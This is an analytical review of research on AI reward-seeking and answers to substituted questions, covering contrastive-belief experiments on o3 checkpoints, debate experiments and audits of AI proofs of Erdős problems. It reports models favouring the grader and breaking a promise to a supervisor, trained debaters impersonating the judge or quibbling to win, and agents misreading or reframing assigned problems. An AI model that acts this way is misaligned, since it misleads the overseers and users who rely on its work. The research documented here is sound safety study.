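*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

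Their method has four steps:

1. Write a description of a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. Have a language model expand it into thousands of articles, style guides, transcripts and other documents, and fine-tune a copy of the model on them.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
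4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use list comprehensions.

The measure is

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means that the code follows the grader's preference. The main results use the difference in log-odds, which is still informative when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. The documents described only what each party wanted, never what AI models did, so imitation can't explain the gap. The two parties also needed opposing preferences. In early trials, documents about one party's preference led models to assume that everyone else shared it, so a model that switched to comprehensions might have been trying to please its users.

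To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That explanation is plausible, but small gaps in the grader's favour probably warrant some caution.

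They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

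The same method also changed how often the model acted honestly. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its work only by using it. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped those preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, respectively.

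The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents. So believing that the grader rewards finishing tasks changed the checkpoint's behavior little, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. A model like this might substitute a dose for an answer to the son's real question because it expects raters to like claims they can look up, but it might answer the real question if it expected raters to insist on that.

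Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found that none adequately accounted for the growth. The small changes between other parties also count against the idea that the model became readier to act on any new belief. The researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding tasks with an automated grader in mind. They varied what the grader would reward but not how confidently it could judge, so link 2 remains untested.

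One example does show a model answering a different request. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt suggests that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and returns 4. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Anyone who had read the request would notice the swap. An advice question like the son's is more worrying because a swap there would be harder to notice.

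### Why rewarded habits spread

Training can make a habit more common even if no evaluator rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a very simple model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The reward depended only on each action's hidden quality, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common in training when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The results closely followed the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the change in a trait to how strongly that trait is associated with reproductive success.

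Dosing replies could become more common after training even if no rater prefers doses to advice. These replies might tend to be short, precise and correct, and raters might reward those qualities. The increase would then support link 3 but not link 2, because raters' confidence about doses may not have affected their ratings. To test whether it did, an experimenter would have to vary how easily raters can judge doses while keeping the replies the same.

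How fast a habit spreads depends on how common it is to begin with. The odds rule gave only the end point of training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supplies a formula for the speed under the method that Rad and colleagues analysed, which scores each reply against others to the same prompt:

gain per batch = k × π × A

Here π is the share of replies that show the behavior, A is their average score relative to the group, in standard deviations, and k is a constant that depends on the training set-up. The gain is the increase in the logarithm of the behavior's weight. Relative scores average to zero across the group, so if replies with the behavior score g standard deviations above the rest on average, A is (1 − π)g.

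If dosing replies start at 5%, they gain about a fifth as much per batch as they would at 50%, and if they start at 0.1%, about 1/250 as much. A rare habit may therefore hardly spread during a short run, even if the reward would eventually make it dominant, so a before-and-after comparison could miss it. In tests across 318 training runs, the Beam report's predictions were more accurate when they combined a behavior's starting frequency with its reward advantage than when they used starting frequency alone.

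Variety in training may favour reward-seeking over narrower habits. Giving doses earns approval only on certain medical questions, but working out what the grader wants could earn it on almost any task. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough diversity it dominates by the end even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. For question substitution, such measurements could show whether replies that give doses become more common because of what raters can judge or because of something else they have in common.

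## Debate experiments and the choice of what to argue about

The rater who approves the dosing reply works alone, and nobody reminds her that the son asked about switching drugs. Under a proposed method called debate, she would also hear from a second model with an incentive to object. Debate experiments are therefore relevant to whether a switch to a different question would stay hidden (link 4). A few also trained the debaters, which makes them relevant to link 3. The experiments provide little evidence on link 2 because they didn't compare judges' confidence about the question asked with their confidence about a substitute question.

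### Two models and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game with five steps:

1. Two models see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because the debate follows one line of argument to a point the judge can settle. A debater needs to expose only one flaw to win, even if the opponent made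 several arguments. Alice would lose if she abandoned Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii.

Debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, each model does best by telling the truth, and the judge can know much less than the models do. In complexity theory terms, a judge who checks one model's answers can supervise problems in the class NP. If the players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, debate extends this to PSPACE, which includes working out the best play in long board games.

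Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the classifier. The honest player argued for the true digit and the liar for a false one. When the six pixels were chosen at random instead, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. The honest player won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name a digit in advance, but only 74.4% if any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, those figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Much of the honest player's advantage therefore came from holding the liar to a fixed claim.

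### From a policy to a quotation

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a city was wise to make its buses free. Alice argues that it was, and Bob argues that the money should have been spent on more frequent buses. Bob also mentions in passing that the city auditor called free travel "unaffordable", when the auditor actually wrote "unaffordable without new revenue". Alice has no good answer about frequency, so she spends her next turn on the misquotation. The judge checks the auditor's report, sees that Alice is right, and declares her the winner. The judge is sure of her verdict and Alice said nothing false, but the verdict rests on whether Bob quoted the auditor accurately, which doesn't settle whether the policy was wise.

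Bob could expose Alice's tactic by admitting his mistake about the quotation and asking how it affects his case. His argument about frequency doesn't depend on the auditor, and Alice still hasn't answered it. If Bob had argued only that the city would run out of money, with the auditor as his sole evidence, Alice's attack would have been a fair reply to the original question. So the judge needs to ask whether her view of the policy depends on who is right about the quotation.

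The rule that one flaw is enough makes Alice's tactic more attractive. Irving and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence. Debaters would state how confident they are in each piece, and an opponent could attack a weak one only if the debater had overstated that confidence. They also suggest telling judges to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". Alice's point about the quotation is true, so the judge could reject it only for not being useful enough.

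### Evasion and shifting definitions

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that an OpenAI team ran in late 2019. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted non-expert judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

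Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked their own to steer the discussion away from their weak points. They also often broke the problem down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. This is close to question substitution, because a judge who checks each claim will find nothing wrong. The honest debater seemed to do worse when they had to attack this breakdown instead of presenting their own argument.

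The team responded by splitting the debate into rounds. Each debater made a few short claims, and the other could object to them. The debater who made the claim could either concede an objection, which then became part of the argument, or challenge it. The next round was about one of the challenged objections, and whoever won that round won the debate. Under these rules, Bob could concede the misquotation without losing.

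More rigid rules also exposed the problem of debaters shifting the meaning of their words. In one of the team's examples, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He supports this by claiming that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". This is true if the range includes 5, but then he has counted 5 twice, because it is also one of the three primes up to 5. If the range excludes 5, only 7 is left and the claim is false. He can use whichever meaning suits the objection he is answering.

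The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater could question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know what was argued later, so it can't adjust its definition to fit. The honest debater then knows which claim to attack or, if the answers are inconsistent, can show the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the team designed substitutes, such as putting the question to a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. In the bus debate, Bob could ask a copy of Alice, saved before he mentioned the auditor, what her case depends on.

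Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* describes two further changes. One let debaters argue about which overall answer a set of claims supported, because claims that are each true can be misleading together. The other added a "question-definer", who ruled on what the original question meant without seeing the debate, so a debater couldn't steer the ruling by first making one reading look attractive. The team added this role to settle ambiguities in the physics puzzles and did not test whether it stops debaters from changing the subject.

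### Arguments with a hidden flaw

The same report describes a problem that the new rules did not solve. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that contains a fatal error without either debater knowing where it is. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is a very large number whose prime factors nobody has found. The honest debater can prove that factors exist without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. The honest debater can only insist that there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example, but as far as they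 could tell, debaters could build less obvious versions for all of the physics questions they had been studying.

The problem of obfuscated arguments helps explain why a debater might change the question, although an obfuscated argument doesn't itself change it. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A geriatrician's advice to the son might rest partly on having seen many patients like his mother. Debate gives her no easy way to convey that experience to a judge, but she can defend a dose by citing the label.

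In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) change the opponent's task. In the earlier type of debate they analyze, one debater splits a problem into smaller claims and the other must pick out a false one. In their version, a prover still splits the problem, but an estimator only has to give each claim a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities.

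Suppose exactly one of 100 claims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 99% chance of being true. Together these estimates imply one expected error, which is enough to reject an argument that needs all 100 claims. The prover can't exploit the estimates, because he doesn't know which one is too high.

The guarantee applies only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An honest argument with 100 essential steps could be unstable, since a dishonest estimator might call each true step 99% likely and leave the prover only one percentage point to dispute in each. The theory also starts from a precisely defined problem. It addresses errors that debaters can't find, whereas anyone who rereads the son's message can see that he asked about switching.

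### Judges who can't see the story

Most early debate experiments with language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Julian Michael describes the set-up in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge, who hasn't, must choose between two answers to a question about it. The baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where the evaluator hears from only one model.

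Debaters could quote from the story, and the system certified that the quotations were genuine. This gave the judge some firm evidence. It also ruled out the diversion used in the bus debate, because nobody could gain by disputing a quotation's accuracy. A debater could still choose a genuine passage that had little to do with the question.

In the first experiments with this kind of task, one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many of judges' errors under human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent could have pointed the judge to that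 evidence.

Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and found that making them more persuasive improved judges' accuracy. A single persuasive consultant can have the opposite effect. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Kenton and colleagues (2024) replaced human judges with weaker language models on many kinds of task and found that, when the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

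In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went further and trained the debaters, again on questions about stories, each with two possible answers. This training made judges more accurate, which earlier attempts had not done.

Consultancy doesn't represent a deployed chatbot well, because a chatbot chooses its own answer and is often right more than half the time. So even if debate does much better than consultancy, it might not improve ordinary RLHF by as much.

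### Recent judges, human and artificial

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known topics in science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life. It had 507 human judges across five experiments, and its debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives judges' accuracy before and after they heard the arguments.

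| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, in Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| People, in Carro and colleagues | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in Carro and colleagues | 85.3% to 78.9% | 84.4% to 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2, in Carro and colleagues | 84.8% to 90.4% | not tested |
| Gemma-3-4B, in Carro and colleagues | 72.3% to 47.5% | not tested |

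Debate helped people in both studies. The 16-point rise that Carro and colleagues report probably overstates the effect, since that group happened to start well below 50% and some of the gain may be a return towards chance. The language models' results varied much more, and Claude Sonnet 4's fall under debate was not statistically significant. These models could often answer without help, so debate was less likely to improve their verdicts and more likely to confuse them.

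Both studies measured judges' confidence. Rahman and colleagues report that debate made judges' confidence match their accuracy more closely, while a single adviser tended to raise confidence whether or not the judge was right. In a pooled sample of human judges, Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of verdicts after debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Confidence was therefore informative, but about a quarter of the confident verdicts were wrong.

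Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway judges when the evidence stayed the same. Each of 369 people read a debate about which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to information introduced early on. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one of six language models, so less carefully selected rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

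One of the seven fallacies was the straw man, in which a debater attacks a distorted version of what the opponent said. That is a kind of substitution, but the study can't isolate its effect from that of the other six, and the combined effect of 7.1 points was not statistically significant.

Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of those who relied on other things, such as motive. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a judge who prefers concrete evidence isn't necessarily being led away from the question. A footprint can settle who committed a burglary, even though a drug label can't settle whether to change drugs.

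In nearly all of these studies, the researchers chose the question and assigned the debaters two opposing answers. The judge had to pick one of the two, so a debater could distract her but couldn't replace the question she had to answer. Carro and colleagues also made each debater keep to a general position, because they feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same view in different words. High accuracy under such rules shows that debate can help a judge choose between given answers, but it shows little about what models would argue over if they could choose.

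### Training the critic

In two recent projects, researchers let a model write its own answer and trained a critic to attack it. Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics problems. One model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticized it. A weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that she won, and Bob received the rest. As in the prover-verifier experiment, the problems had answer keys, but here the researchers used them only to measure accuracy.

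When the researchers trained Alice without Bob, she learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and sometimes by declaring the problem flawed. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob as critic, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and then held up through further training. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%.

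This is good evidence that an opponent can limit some of the damage from optimizing for approval. But Bob's behavior is more relevant to the choice of what to argue about. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, which the judge found convincing even though only the final answer was supposed to count. He also learned to quibble over the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles occasionally won some votes but seldom a majority.

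A skipped step can be a sign that the answer is wrong, so Bob's objections were sometimes relevant. But whether a solution is fully justified is a different question from whether its answer is right, and it is probably easier for a weak judge to assess, because checking the answer might require solving the problem.

Wells and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case in *Research update: RL on Debate Games*. They trained a similar pair on mathematics problems with a much weaker judge. The critic learned to complain in strong language that solutions were not "a complete proof", and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The solutions still became more accurate. The researchers attribute the critic's behavior mainly to the fact that it was rewarded only for rejections and spoke last. Their plots come from one training run per condition. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar failure when they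 let critiques grow long. Bob won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length, and a word limit fixed this.

Both projects provide some evidence for link 3, because the critics' arguments changed during training. However, this evidence concerns the critics more than the answers. The solutions still addressed the assigned problem, and the researchers scored them against the answer key. Neither project measured whether the judge was more confident about missing steps than about final answers.

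### Ground that suits both debaters

Wells and colleagues had also tried letting both debaters propose answers. The two often proposed essentially the same solution. They then either agreed, if the rules allowed it, or argued about superficial or irrelevant details instead of the core of the question. This observation is informal, but it fits the worry that an opponent won't always bring the debate back to the question.

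Bob loses whatever Alice gains by moving the dispute to a quotation, so he has a reason to object, but he will do so only if objecting works better than his alternatives. Suppose Alice's argument about the quotation raises her chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Bob can win back 10 points by disputing the quotation, or 2 by returning to bus frequency, which the judge finds hard to assess. He can also object that the quotation doesn't settle the question. If a share h of judges then disregard the quotation, he wins back 15h points on average.

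Objecting is better than returning to bus frequency if h is above about 13%, but it is better than disputing the quotation only if h is above two thirds. Below two thirds, both debaters do best by arguing about the quotation, although they can't both gain from it. These numbers are invented, and the debate studies didn't measure h. Rogers and Norton's listeners tolerated a dodge to a similar topic even when they remembered the question. This suggests that h could be low, but nobody had pointed out the dodge to them.

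In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argues that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when jurors make different mistakes, so they would help less with this problem if most people find a quotation easier to judge than a transport policy. In the study by Carro and colleagues, combining the votes of several people raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, but the researchers had fixed the question they voted on.

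Judges could also be too quick to accept the objection that an answer changed the question, which would give critics a new way to defeat answers that had addressed the original one. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by limiting how much it could reason, Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable.

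## Expert checks of answers to open problems

Experts who check AI answers to open problems have to judge whether the AI answered the right question, which judges in most of the debate experiments never had to do. The experts have no answer key, and a valid proof is worth little if it proves something other than what the person who posed the problem meant. Their checks are therefore direct evidence on link 1 (a different question). They provide very little evidence on links 2 and 3, because nobody compared evaluators' confidence about different questions or models' behavior before and after training.

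### Thirteen answers out of 700

Paul Erdős posed thousands of mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects on a website. From 2 to 9 December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's output and how mathematicians judged it.

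Aletheia's own verifier passed answers to 212 of the problems. Mathematicians then narrowed these to 27 candidates. Most weren't specialists in the relevant area, so they worked quickly and accepted that they might make some mistakes. Specialists then studied the 27 closely and consulted outside experts. The team couldn't grade 12 of the 212 answers, for example because the question was open-ended. It graded the other 200 as follows.

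| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for a reading Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25% |
| Valid for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 valid answers, 50 addressed the wrong question, and many of those 50 were trivial. Ordinary mistakes were still far more common than misreadings, and the table doesn't show which reading of the question the flawed answers were based on.

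Non-specialists also seem to have caught many of the misreadings. If all 13 good answers were among the 27 candidates, at most 14 of the misreadings were too, so the non-specialists must have set aside the other 36 or more. But Feng and colleagues say the longest and most arduous step was working out whether the remaining answers were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem.

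These results are from a November 2025 model, which the team later called substantially weaker than its January 2026 successor. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics since then. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem from 1946 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*).

### How a proof of the wrong statement gets approved

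Aletheia has three parts, all using Google's Gemini model. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws in it, and a reviser tries to fix them. They repeat this until the verifier approves a solution or they reach a set limit on attempts. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, explains that the model catches more of its own mistakes when it checks a finished answer separately from the reasoning that produced it. The researchers suggest that training may encourage a model to guess or bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

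Separating the two steps helps with errors in a proof, but not much if both start from a misreading of the problem. For example, a problem might involve the convolution of two functions f and g. In additive convolution, the value at n is the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n. In Dirichlet convolution, it is the sum over all pairs with ab = n. If f and g both equal 1 at every positive whole number, the value at 6 is 5 under the first definition and 4 under the second. Mathematicians use both definitions, so a problem that doesn't specify one is ambiguous.

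Suppose the generator picks the unintended definition and finds a short proof. The verifier can confirm that every step follows and that the definition is standard. Without information about which definition the site uses, it has no basis for rejecting the proof, and the loop ends with an approved proof of the wrong statement.

The loop can also favour easy readings even if neither part is biased towards them. The agent tries again whenever an attempt fails, as attempts at the intended problem usually do, but an attempt at an easy misreading succeeds and ends the search. If the agent misread a problem in 9% of attempts, and its attempts were independent, ten attempts would include at least one misreading 61% of the time. Real revisions build on earlier attempts, so the effect is probably smaller, but it still favours easy readings.

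This is a kind of optimization for approval, because the agent keeps searching until an evaluator accepts something. But the search happens while the agent is working and doesn't change the model, so it isn't evidence that training produces substitution. It also isn't clear how much the loop contributed. The team ran Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same underlying model without Aletheia's loop, only on the 13 problems that Aletheia had answered properly, and it solved 8. Running it on the other 50 might have shown whether it misread them less often than Aletheia did.

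The verifier's confidence is no more informative. It approved 137 flawed answers, so its approval was weak evidence even that a proof was valid. The team didn't measure whether its confidence was higher for the easy readings than for the intended ones.

### Easy readings or missing definitions

Feng and colleagues write in the companion paper that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to misinterpret it "in a way that is easiest to answer", even if an expert would find that reading obviously unintended. They compare this to specification gaming. Their remark is very close to the hypothesis, but a question that is easy to answer isn't necessarily one whose answer is easy to judge.

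In their report on the audit, Feng and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation for the misreadings. Most came from confusion between valid meanings of a technical term. Bloom's site sets out its conventions for these terms, but the team hadn't given them to Aletheia. Other misreadings came from errors or omissions on the site or in Erdős's own papers, which made some problems too easy.

Both explanations could be true. Missing definitions may have created the ambiguity, and a preference for easy problems may have decided which reading the agent chose. But the audit isn't good evidence for such a preference, because a misreading that makes a problem harder will rarely lead to a valid proof. Even if the agent chose its readings at random, most of the misreadings that graders found among valid answers would be ones that made the problem easier.

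Because of the same selection effect, misreading may have been less common than it looks. Suppose Aletheia misread only 63 of the 700 problems (9%) and solved 80% of the misread versions, but solved only 2% of the 637 it read correctly. It would then have about 50 valid answers to unintended questions and 13 to intended ones, which matches the audit. These rates are invented, but they show that an agent can read most problems correctly even when most of its valid answers are to unintended questions.

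In a later test, in February 2026, the team ran Aletheia twice on FirstProof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Each run used a newer model than the audit had and returned answers to six of the problems. Experts classed only one of these 12 answers as a misinterpretation, and the other run answered that problem correctly.

This fits the idea that missing definitions caused most of the trouble, since the people who wrote the FirstProof problems presumably stated them carefully. But the models were also better, and every problem had a known solution, so the models were more often able to solve the problem as intended. Running the newer models on the Erdős problems, with and without the site's definitions, would distinguish between these explanations.

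### Two problems up close

Erdős-75 is about infinite graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points share a colour. The problem asks whether a graph can need ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity) while its finite pieces meet a sparseness condition. For every ε > 0, each large enough piece with n points must contain more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them.

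Aletheia answered yes, with a short argument:

1. A 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson provides a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, but in which any finite piece needing k colours (for k of at least 3) has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points.
2. A piece with n points therefore needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours.
3. Points of the same colour are never joined, so the most common colour gives at least n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3) unjoined points.
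4. For large n, this is more than n^(1−ε).

A piece with 65,536 points, for example, needs at most 7 colours, so it has more than 9,300 points with no lines between them.

The proof is correct, but outside experts then pointed out that the site's version wasn't the problem Erdős had intended. The site had accurately copied the problem from one of his papers, where he had misstated it, though he had stated it correctly in two others.

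Another of Feng and colleagues' models answered the problem as the site states it, but not the stronger version Erdős was looking for. The stronger version, they explain, requires a graph that has only ℵ₁ points as well as needing ℵ₁ colours, and the graph in the model's proof has more than ℵ₁ points.

The models answered the question as written, and most mathematicians would have read it the same way. Whether this counts as link 1 depends on what a competent reader has to know. The answers address the question if she only has to know graph theory, but not if she also has to know Erdős's other papers. Either way, checking the proofs more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

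The statement of Erdős-728 was vague rather than mistaken. It asks how large a + b − n can be when a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Without further conditions, the question has a trivial answer. If b = n, both expressions equal a! n!, so the first always divides the second, and a + b − n equals a, which can be as large as you like. Requiring a and b to stay some fixed fraction below n rules this out.

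*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how people settled on what the problem meant. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof by two AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle had translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof resolved one version of the problem, but it wasn't clear that Erdős had meant that version. Participants in the site's forum decided that the proof was only a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could handle the version they had agreed on, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof of that too.

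Both proofs were machine-checked, but only the second resolved the problem. The same systems solved the intended version within two days of someone specifying it, so inability doesn't explain why the first proof fell short. But the forum settled on that version only after seeing the first proof, so this case is closer to an ambiguous prompt than to substitution.

### Agreeing on the statement first

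*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, relies on an expert's judgment before models attempt the problems. It contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, which Bloom had selected for their interest and difficulty. Each has a fixed statement in Lean, and a model has to prove or disprove exactly that statement. Where a problem was vague or had several versions, Bloom chose the version that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest.

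A program called Comparator checks each submission. It accepts a proof only if the statement and every definition it depends on are identical to those in the trusted copy. A model therefore can't pass by proving an easier version or redefining a term.

Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. The other four, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. In less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved 5 of the 68 at least once. One of these solutions disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1931. These scores aren't directly comparable with Aletheia's 13 out of 700, because Bloom picked hard problems and the models also had to write their proofs in Lean. But the failed attempts here did not end in valid proofs of something else.

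This protection depends on the accuracy of the formal statements. Fifty of them came from an existing library, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that errors may remain and says it is seeking further expert review.

In an earlier project without this kind of selection, some results did not clearly answer the original problems. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. All nine results were formally verified, but someone still had to decide which of them answered Erdős's questions. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. One of the other three depended on what "density" meant. The agent had disproved the statement for one meaning and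 proved it for another, and a third meaning is still open.

Few questions outside mathematics could be fixed in this way. Nobody can write a formal statement of whether an 84-year-old should stop taking warfarin. Even within mathematics, it can take a lot of work. Epoch AI notes that the proof resolving the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result missing from the standard library.

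### Two rejected research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference.

Both reviewers rejected what they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Their main complaints were that the data was small, hand-picked or artificial, that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence, and that the writing was very hard to understand. Neither reviewer rejected a paper mainly for answering the wrong question, though both agents drifted from what they had been asked.

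One agent had to design a detector for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The detector had to raise an alarm when the model's accuracy dropped on new data, and it had to do so using features specific to that type of model. The agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then "reframed the goal", as Kirgis and colleagues put it, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It also offered a detector that used only the model's predictions and none of those features.

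The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few failed attempts don't establish that something is impossible. A convincing proof of impossibility would have answered the original question well, so the problem was the evidence. Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations, so link 4 (non-disclosure) is missing here. The agent also had to produce a paper, whereas Aletheia could report that it had found no solution.

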